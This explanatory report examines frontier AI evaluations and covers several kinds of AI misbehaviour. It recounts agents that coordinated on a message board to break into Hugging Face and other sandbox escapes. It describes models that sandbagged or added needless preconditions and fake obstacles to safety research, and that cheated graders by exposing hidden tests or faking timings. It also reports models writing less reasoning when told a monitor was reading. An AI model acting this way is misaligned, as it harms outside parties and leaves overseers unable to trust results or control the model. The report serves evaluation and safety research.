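OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and the rest were copies of Sol, neither of which was a helpful-only model.

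These figures are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had Sol do most of the reading. They warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

#### Tasks without a solution

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agent that started the main board had first concluded, apparently correctly, that its task was impossible to solve in the intended way. It then asked the other agents for ideas.

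OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to find and join the board. Agents work longest on the tasks they can't solve, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate. But both point to a fault in the test, which gave agents very large budgets and didn't reward them for reporting that a task was broken.

The number of tasks is 898 in OpenAI's incident report and 869 in its system card for GPT-5.6. According to the blogger kenhuangus, the numbers differ because the full collection has 898 tasks and the first public release includes 869 of them.

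The number of impossible tasks is less certain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. One likely reason is that OpenAI's grader did not check which flaw an attack had used, so a model could pass an "impossible" task by exploiting a different flaw.

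The missing check also made the break-in pointless. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, and they could have submitted them and passed. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second grader that examines how the model obtained the flag, and they expected to fail that check. OpenAI first said that the agents attacked to steal solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted clues about how to fool the second grader, which OpenAI was not using.

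OpenAI's system card nevertheless describes the second grader as part of the test. If the card's scores came from the July setup, some of the successes may have relied on the wrong flaw.

#### What the models had learned

Bad tasks explain why agents got stuck, but not why they attacked another company. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and continued anyway. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, one because the attack was "clearly unethical", so the models could make that judgement and act on it.

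OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to faulty training tasks. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the environment that held the original, copied the library and earned the reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing increased as the run went on. A faulty test later prompted the model to repeat the habit it had learned in training.

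### Other tests that crossed their boundaries

Several similar cases came to light within weeks. The table separates three possible causes in the best-documented ones.

| Test | Containment | Task design | Model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Unknown flaws in a shared service opened a way out | Many tasks had no solution | Most agents on the board knowingly went out of scope |
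| AISI's simulated networks | Testers deliberately allowed internet access | No rules on how to use that access | Sol used real accounts and services it did not need |
| Irregular's hacking puzzles | A misconfiguration allowed internet access | The fictional target had the name of a real website | The model apparently mistook the real site for the target |

The last two cases come from OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). In the Irregular case, the testers told the model that it had no internet access. It attacked a real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. A working network barrier would have prevented this. Better training probably would not have, because the model had reason to treat the site as part of the exercise.

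AISI wanted its agents to download tools as a human attacker would, so it left internet access on and switched off the cyber classifiers. It identified 19 events outside the test's scope, two of them by Sol. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, and it put a server containing attack code on the open internet, where the code had no effect. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

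The other 17 events involved another developer's models. AISI's instructions had named several systems as out of scope but had not explained how agents could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Unclear rules may not be the whole explanation, because Sol could have completed the task without touching any outside account.

Anthropic separately disclosed that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A case involving Meta was closer to Irregular's. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that one of Meta's unreleased models hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. Irregular has reported related incidents involving other developers'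 models in the same testing environment, so one badly configured environment can expose several companies' models.

The 20 September escape at OpenAI, which led to the company's 11-day halt, happened during training and also began with a misconfigured network. Misconfiguration is thus a more frequent cause than any hacking technique. It is probably the easiest of these causes to fix, though a capable model may find the next misconfiguration before staff do.

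### Safer ways to run the tests

The safeguards that OpenAI left out in July included classifiers and monitors. The classifiers had to be off because they would have blocked the attacks that ExploitGym requires. The monitors, which read a model's reasoning and alert staff, would not have lowered its score. OpenAI already used them on many training runs, but not on these tests. A developer can therefore remove the safeguards that hide an ability and keep those that confine the model.

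In August, OpenAI extended this monitoring to its tests. It has also put risky workloads in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and removed the package service from the sandboxes. Other measures include decoys that reveal an intruder, automated attacks on the sandboxes, and tools for halting a whole class of tests at once. OpenAI is also reviewing how it agrees with outside testers on the scope of a test, internet access, the handling of credentials and the conditions for stopping.

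#### Evidence that the precautions work

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident before running the comparison, so the monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The rule that staff must pause an activity when they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes deals more directly with the failure of 27 June.

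OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments.

A reduction of that size matters because tests involve so many agents. If, for illustration, 20,000 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one would escape is 86%. If each agent's chance were 100 times smaller, that figure would fall to 2%. The July agents were not independent, because one that found a way out could tell the rest. Cutting off communication may therefore matter as much as improving each agent's conduct. A developer would also need to check that the customer instructions do not reduce the ability it is trying to measure.

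The September escape shows that the new controls did not stop a research model from reaching the internet two months later.

The precautions have required computing power for monitoring and pauses in training. OpenAI reports that they also took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and did not automatically allow less risky cyber tests to restart, so for a time it had less evidence about its models' cyber abilities.

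#### Guarding helpful-only models

A helpful-only version needs the same containment and tighter control of its weights. Other agents might also be able to recruit it more easily. In July, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A model trained to comply with every request would have even less reason to hesitate.

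A developer also has to keep track of every copy. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It then moved the versions into restricted storage and removed the copies left elsewhere. A helpful-only model made for a single test is easier to protect if the developer plans from the start where to keep its copies and when to delete them.

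### Should developers run fewer of these tests?

There is a serious case for testing unrestricted models less. The July test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part, and the research model was never going to be released to the public. The test was also partly wasted, because agents that spend days trying to deceive a grader reveal little about how well they can exploit the assigned flaw. One of METR's investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

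But stopping the tests would leave much of the danger in place. The agents first escaped in May, during ordinary training that included a spreadsheet task, and the September escape also happened in training. A developer that never measured cyber ability would still be running capable agents, and would know less about how strong their sandboxes needed to be. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and attackers will not limit their use of those models out of concern for safety.

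Defenders sometimes need unrestricted models too. Cyber classifiers obstructed METR's investigation until OpenAI switched them off. For part of the analysis, OpenAI also supplied a version of Sol without guardrails.

Developers have to contain a model before anyone has measured what it can do, and this is the hardest problem for those who favour testing. OpenAI had tested its July sandbox, but had assumed a less capable model. Developers can reduce the problem by working in stages. They can first have an earlier model attack the sandbox, then run a few agents on tasks with known solutions, and increase the number of agents and their budgets only if nothing escapes.

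The evidence supports continuing these tests under such limits, and postponing any test until its containment has withstood an attack by a model of similar strength. Testers would lose little information under some of the limits. Leaving out the 198 unsolved tasks would not change how OpenAI's existing models compare, because all of those models scored zero on them. A stronger model might solve some, so the developer could keep these tasks for a small, closely watched run.

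## Can a model's behaviour under test mislead the testers?

A well-contained test can still produce misleading results if the model behaves differently in it than it would elsewhere. Testers have encountered four such problems, which distort results in different ways.

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. It cheats when it reaches the goal by a route that the rules forbid or the task should not allow. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work.

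Suppose the locksmith model could answer 34 of the 40 examination questions. If it detected the examination but behaved as usual, it would still score 34. If it deliberately underperformed to avoid restrictions, it might score 20, and if it found the answer sheet in the testing software, it might score 40. If it predicted that the examiner would prefer confident answers, it might express no uncertainty, which could raise or lower the score.

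| Problem | Effect on a capability test | Effect on a safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | None unless the model acts on it, then usually too low | Usually too favourable, but too harsh if the model thinks the danger is pretend |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Too favourable if the model plays the attacker |
| Cheating | Too high if nobody notices | Little effect on refusal tests |
| Reasoning about graders | Often too high, unpredictable if the model guesses wrong | Often too favourable, unpredictable if the model guesses wrong |

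Sandbagging affects safeguard tests because testers often have a model attack the safeguards or try to evade a monitor. If that model deliberately underperforms, the defences look stronger than they are.

### How often models notice a test

OpenAI published results from two outside groups for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, found that 16% of Sol's samples contained a statement that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model's conduct matches what its developer intends), compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. AISI gave Sol safety research to do and looked for sabotage. It found signs of test awareness in 3.2% of cases in the plain version of the test, and in 9% when it placed Sol in a context where sabotage had already begun.

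The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 also notes this result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic uses a different measure. According to the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), its investigators examine the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

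Nobody can rank the models by these rates, because the rates count different things. Apollo's figure counts cases where a model states that it is in a test. AISI's 96% includes cases where the model only considers the possibility, and Anthropic's 43% counts cases where the awareness affects what the model does. Longer runs also give a model more chances to mention a test. If it had an independent 3% chance of doing so at each step, it would mention a test in 3% of one-step runs and 95% of 100-step runs. Some tests also contain more clues than others, and testers don't always see the same material. AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the earlier OpenAI models it used for comparison.

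Apollo's two figures at least come from the same tester, but the fall from 43% to 16% need not mean that Sol noticed fewer tests. The stated rate is the share of tests a model notices multiplied by the share of those in which it mentions it. A rate of 16% could mean that Sol noticed 20% of the tests and mentioned it in 80% of those, or that it noticed 80% and mentioned it in 20%. Apollo makes the same caveat. In OpenAI's own measurements, by contrast, Sol reasoned openly about graders slightly more than GPT-5.5 did at matched reasoning effort. On some tests this open reasoning became much rarer during Sol's training, which could mean that Sol reasoned about graders less or only that it stopped writing that reasoning down.

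Models sometimes consider whether they are being tested but don't say so. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### What awareness does to the results

A model that notices it is being tested may still misjudge the test's purpose. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. If it had tried to adapt its behaviour to please the testers, it would often have adapted to the wrong purpose.

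Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, although the usual worry is that they behave best when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reasoned a lot about graders and heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this gap arises partly from what a model believes the test is measuring. For instance, a model might mistake a warning for part of a puzzle it is meant to solve. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test could be used to rank them even though it overestimated how often they would misbehave.

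A model that suspects it is being tested can also be more likely to cause real harm. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that makes this mistake in a test can also make it in deployment.

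Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not if it came from awareness. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader who learns that the rate is 43% doesn't know which way to correct the results.

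### Doing less without saying so

Until recently, most evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, came from models that testers had told to do it. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could underperform on request but that it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Apollo later gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and Sol's accuracy did not drop.

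OpenAI reported more troubling findings about GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. Staff had noticed since August that Astra added needless preconditions to safety research, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes how OpenAI tested this. Researchers made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capability work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

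OpenAI then removed runs in stages to see what accounted for the gap.

| Runs that OpenAI kept | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Runs without an open refusal | 5 |
| Of those, runs without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Of those, runs without any stated ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that looked only for refusals and stated decisions to hold back would have missed most of the problem. The last row links the gap to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it, since the runs with doubts may also have involved the most dangerous-looking tasks. However, the gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which supports the link.

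The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points by the end. OpenAI found one grader that, in certain tests, scored quiet withholding above both full help and open refusal, but could not establish that it caused the gap. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests. Silent withholding was probably more common than this, because the experiment showed that Astra can do less without writing down a decision to do so.

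OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The blogger thezvi collects other researchers' reactions in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks safety research resembles work that models have learned to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse it outright. An OpenAI employee had described the model as uncomfortable with such work, and the researcher Neel Nanda responded that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Hobbhahn and Nanda may both be right, but the motive makes little difference to a tester. If Astra quietly does a poor job of attacking a monitor, the monitor gets a good result whether or not it is effective.

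According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Cheating for a higher score

Cheating has made at least one major capability measurement unusable. METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the time a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests in one task, and extracted source code containing the expected answer in another. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs.

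| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The usual rule may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while the most generous one gives it credit for beating the test software. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

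Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. In April 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 manipulated its scoring in 1% to 2% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one speed test, o3 replaced the timing functions so that its program appeared to run very fast. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests, and that more capable models did not clearly try more often. Sol tried in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%.

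Faulty tasks encourage cheating, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible, Sol ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but its reviewers may have missed some.

METR took some comfort from how visible Sol's faults were, because if OpenAI could catch this much cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse. METR would therefore worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

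### Remedies

Testers can make tasks more realistic to give a model less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI warns that this becomes less effective over time, because newer models spot inconsistencies in tool responses and invented data that earlier ones missed. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Realistic details may also fail to convince a model that a task is real. In AISI's July test the people were real, but Mythos 5 still attacked them. Testers can't make a cyberattack much more realistic than that without endangering someone.

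Testers can use data from deployment to give a model real requests without real consequences. When OpenAI had Sol answer in copies of past conversations, it found hardly any reasoning about graders. For coding agents, OpenAI also has to simulate the tools. It asked a copy of Sol to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones, and the copy chose the simulated run 42% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. In the simulation, Sol took actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did, and monitoring of actual internal use found a similar increase. But ordinary users rarely ask for a virus or a three-day attack on a browser, so this method reveals little about the limits of a model's capabilities.

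Reading a model's written reasoning has caught much of the misbehaviour described here. In AISI's tests of Sol, monitors that could read the reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable. However, AISI also found that models often did not reason about their cheating in writing, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute, since the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models reported about 16% of the misbehaviour they should have reported, and none of the most severe.

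Newer models also have more control over their written reasoning. Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra sometimes wrote far less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI has not seen Astra hide one line of thought inside text about something else, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the range of such tasks is growing. Without written working, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports, whereas the previous best model in AISI's tests managed problems of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude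 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Studying a model's internal activity can reveal what its written reasoning omits. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that the company regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment when the written reasoning showed neither. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack, and someone has to interpret the signals. A sign that the model has a test "in mind" also doesn't show what it would have done if it hadn't. To find out, testers could suppress the signal and repeat the test, although suppressing it might disrupt other parts of the model's thinking.

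Testers can check for sandbagging more directly by fine-tuning the model on some correct answers and seeing whether its score on different questions jumps. If ten examples raised the locksmith model from 20 correct answers to 34 on an exam that shared none of those questions, the model had probably been holding back, because ten examples could hardly have taught it so much about locks. OpenAI used a related method on Astra. It suspected one training dataset, so it subtracted the weight changes made by that dataset from the finished model. Astra then completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap between the two versions disappeared. OpenAI still could not identify the exact cause, because subtracting weights is not part of normal training and may have changed other things too.

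Fine-tuning works best when testers already have correct answers or a reliable grader. For the hardest capability tests, such as finding an unknown flaw in a browser, they may have neither. After longer training, they also can't easily tell whether the model already had an ability or has just learned it. If the grader rewards cheating, the training will produce more of it.

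## What should a published report contain?

METR published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, each with its rule for counting cheating. Readers would not have known how much the result depended on that rule if METR had published only one estimate.

A report should give readers enough detail to follow the developer's reasoning from the test to the safety claim and see where it might fail. Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 30 out of 40 on the locksmiths' examination and is safe to release. Readers would want to know what kind of burglar the developer has in mind, who wrote and marked the questions, whether the model refused any of them, how much the score varies between runs, how working locksmiths did, and what score would have stopped the release. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), similarly advises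 evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the context of use it is meant to inform, and to document their metrics, data and procedure.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned questions like these into a checklist of 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each test in a model report, a grader awards one point per criterion if the report contains all or most of the information listed, half a point if it contains only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

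Version 1 covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology. For trials with people, it offers preliminary advice and refers researchers to the reporting rules used in medicine. It grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They expected to revise the standard, but version 1 was still the latest in October 2025, when Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to reports on three leading models in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

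The first of the six groups of criteria is threat relevance. The developer should describe the attacker, the route to harm and the ability that the test measures. It should also say which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability, and give a sample question with an answer. Reed and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons but published none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

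The developer reports how the test was built and graded: the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the answers, and how well the graders agreed. The format matters because some formats can hide progress. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's designers later required models to pick every correct answer, the format they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

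The elicitation criteria cover the version tested, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. The developer reports performance as the average or best score, with a margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions, such as different tools.

A report should include baselines that readers can compare the model's score with. If people took the test, the developer should report their number, qualifications and scores, and how much time, help and pay they were given. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was roughly level with them on three more. One comparison favours the model because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, in which they had to find every correct answer.

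The last group concerns interpretation. The developer states its conclusion, which evidence led to it and what evidence would have changed it. It also forecasts how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if the weights will be public. It reports how long its staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed about them. Companies will probably be least comfortable publishing this group, since readers could learn that the safety team had two days to consider the results, or that a third of the team objected.

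#### Which safeguards were active

The criterion on safeguards is especially important because, without it, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 40 on the locksmiths' examination. If it answered every question, it knows very little about locks, but if it refused 30 and got nine of the other ten right, it may know as much as a locksmith.

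To meet the minimum, a developer must name the safeguards that were active in each test, state whether the testers tried to bypass them, and disclose if it tested only a version with reduced safeguards. For full marks, it must also describe how much effort the testers put into bypassing the safeguards, or explain why they didn't try. If refusals affected the result, it should report the number of refusals.

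The list of safeguards should include unlearning, which means training a model to remove its knowledge of dangerous material. After unlearning, the model doesn't refuse questions about the material, so its wrong answers make it look as if it never learned it, although an attacker may be able to recover the knowledge.

A related criterion is that the developer should state whether it tested the version of the model it released and, if not, estimate how the tested and released versions differ in ability. McCaslin and colleagues consider it ideal to test both with and without safeguards. This information takes only a few sentences, and leaving it out can cause confusion, as it did when Meta's summary table described scores from a helpful-only version of Muse Spark as results for the model "as-is".

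### One biology test in the GPT-5.6 system card

The test on unpublished laboratory procedures is useful to check against STREAM because it has open-ended answers and a human baseline. Sol scored 48.0%, above the threshold of 36.4%. The table compares what OpenAI reports about this test with STREAM's main criteria.

| Group | Reported | Missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Novices making a known threat, with laboratory skill as the bottleneck | A sample question; whether a low score would rule out the danger |
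| Construction and grading | 156 short-answer questions about 52 procedures, written by scientists with PhDs and checked by other experts | Who or what marked the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | A general statement that OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds | The safeguards active in this test, the number of refusals, the tools |
| Performance | The best model's score, and charts across levels of reasoning effort | The number of runs and a margin of error |
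| Baselines | 12 independent experts with PhDs, and their 80th percentile | Their average score, and how much time, help and pay they had |
| Interpretation | Treatment of the model as High, possible saturation, and a note that laboratory studies could change the conclusion | Whether OpenAI fixed its criteria in advance, and how long reviewers had |

Arithmetic can partly fill some of the gaps. With 156 questions, 74 correct answers would give 47.4% and 75 would give 48.1%, so the reported 48.0% is probably an average over several runs. If the questions are a fair and independent sample, Sol's true rate is likely to be between 40% and 56%, which is above the threshold. But the scientists wrote three questions about each procedure. If Sol tended to get all three right or all three wrong, the range could be as wide as 34% to 62%, which includes the threshold.

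OpenAI gives an adjusted score for the tacit-knowledge test, but it doesn't say whether Sol refused any questions on this one. When Astra scored 63.5% on the same test two months later, OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. Readers therefore can't work out how much of the 15.5-point difference between Sol and Astra is a difference in ability.

A report should also describe the conditions the experts worked under. A threshold of 36.4% might reflect a full day's work with a search engine or an hour's work without one. In the second case, Sol's lead over the experts would mean much less.

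None of these gaps undermines OpenAI's decision, since it treated the GPT-5.6 models as High anyway. They would be much more serious if Sol had scored 34% and OpenAI had used the result to argue that the model was not dangerous. How much detail a report needs depends on the claim it supports, and a developer should have to give the most detail when it wants to rule out a danger.

### What to report about safeguards

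STREAM version 1 does not cover attacks on safeguards, for which readers learn even less from a single score. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote after consulting developers, offers guidance on this and sets out five steps.

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions, so that testers have a specific claim to try to disprove. In the locksmith example, a rule against customers using the model to plan burglaries might become a requirement that the safeguards stop a customer with no security training from getting instructions for opening a common door lock.

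The developer then describes its safeguards. Some block harmful exchanges, some keep certain people off the system, and some keep the other safeguards working over time, for example by fixing new weaknesses. Third, the developer collects evidence from red teaming, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks, with outsiders either running or reviewing the tests. It also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, ideally in a document that outsiders can criticise and the public can read in redacted form. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects such evidence to a decision by presenting the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which estimates risk from the hours red-teamers need to get past the safeguards.

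For an individual attack test, a useful report can be very short. Here is one for the locksmith product, with invented figures:

> Five professional testers spent a total of 300 hours attacking the full product, with trained refusals and classifiers on, from 2 to 20 March. They could see the classifiers' verdicts, which customers cannot, and had accounts exempt from bans. An attack counted as successful if it got complete answers to at least 15 of 20 prohibited questions. Two attacks succeeded, one of them after 40 hours. Under that attack, the model answered 31 of the 40 examination questions correctly, compared with 34 without it. The company has blocked one attack, but the other still works on about one request in ten. On 24 March the company loosened a classifier to reduce false alarms. Since then it has retried only the known attacks.

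A published report should cover the configuration tested, the attackers' access and budget, the criterion for success, the capability that remains after a bypass, the unresolved failures, and any changes since testing, because each could change a reader's view of the results. If the report left out changes since testing, for instance, a reader would not suspect that the released product might have a weakness nobody had looked for.

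The GPT-5.6 system card covers several of these points well. It describes what testers could see that customers could not, and how much of Sol's ability remained under the strongest jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found. Most usefully, it discloses that AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks and expected further testing to find more, which a company has an obvious incentive to leave out.

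Other points are vague. OpenAI gives the number of private red-teaming organisations and the length of the testing period, but not how many hours they spent or how many jailbreaks they found. A universal jailbreak had to work on "multiple examples", which could mean three or 30. AISI's jailbreaks "appeared" to preserve the model's abilities, with no scores given. OpenAI says it mitigated every finding from the private teams before launch, but not whether those teams then tried to jailbreak the final version.

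Readers also need to know about changes to the report. In August, almost a month after publishing the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI added results from an automated attacker and dated the addition. The company also warns that its scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores it first published. Without such notes, someone comparing two system cards could mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the model.

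### Three recommendations from Bowen and colleagues

Bowen and colleagues combine the two kinds of report in their recommendations, which they address to both companies and policymakers:

1. Companies should report a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards, how reliably it refuses with safeguards, and how easily attackers can get around those safeguards. They should do all this even for a model that seems harmless, because its successor may not be.
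2. Companies should at least disclose whether a model crosses each capability threshold. If publishing the details would be dangerous, companies should give them to a trusted government body.
3. Governments should require companies to give their AI safety agencies access to models, including versions without safeguards.

Robustness to attack is the easiest to neglect of the three tests in the first recommendation. A company could publish a capability score and a refusal rate and appear to have covered the model both before and after safeguards, although neither number measures what a determined attacker would get from it. Bowen and colleagues want robustness tests to cover jailbreaks, fine-tuning services and, for open-weight models, what people could do with the weights.

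The second recommendation responds to the main objection to detailed reporting. The third depends on legal duties and on the access that outside testers receive.

### Does detail help attackers?

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it became public. A system card could contain several kinds, most plainly a working jailbreak. An attacker could also use a list of the biological questions that a model answers best, or a detailed threat scenario, which might suggest a plan that nobody had considered.

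OpenAI withheld information of this kind from the GPT-5.6 system card. It developed four scenarios involving new biological threats but published none of them, citing information hazards. The card's section on safeguards summarizes an internal report that also contained details that could help attackers.

The objection is therefore sound, but companies leave out more than it justifies. A terrorist would gain nothing from knowing how many times OpenAI ran the troubleshooting test, how much it paid the 12 experts or whether a person marked the answers. McCaslin and colleagues removed or changed the criteria that experts had flagged as sensitive, and most of the remaining criteria concern ordinary facts about method.

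Some safeguard results are harder to classify. OpenAI reported that its monitor missed more of the difficult cases in cybersecurity than in biology, and so revealed to attackers which field was less well guarded. Attackers could have learned this by trying, but customers and governments could not easily have found it out themselves. Publishing the figures seems right on balance, as long as the missed cases stay private.

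For information that really is dangerous, there are several ways to tell readers something without telling them everything.

#### Reporting only the threshold

A company can report whether a model crossed a threshold and keep the score private. Bowen and colleagues regard this disclosure as a minimum, and readers can use it to tell which safeguards the company's policy requires.

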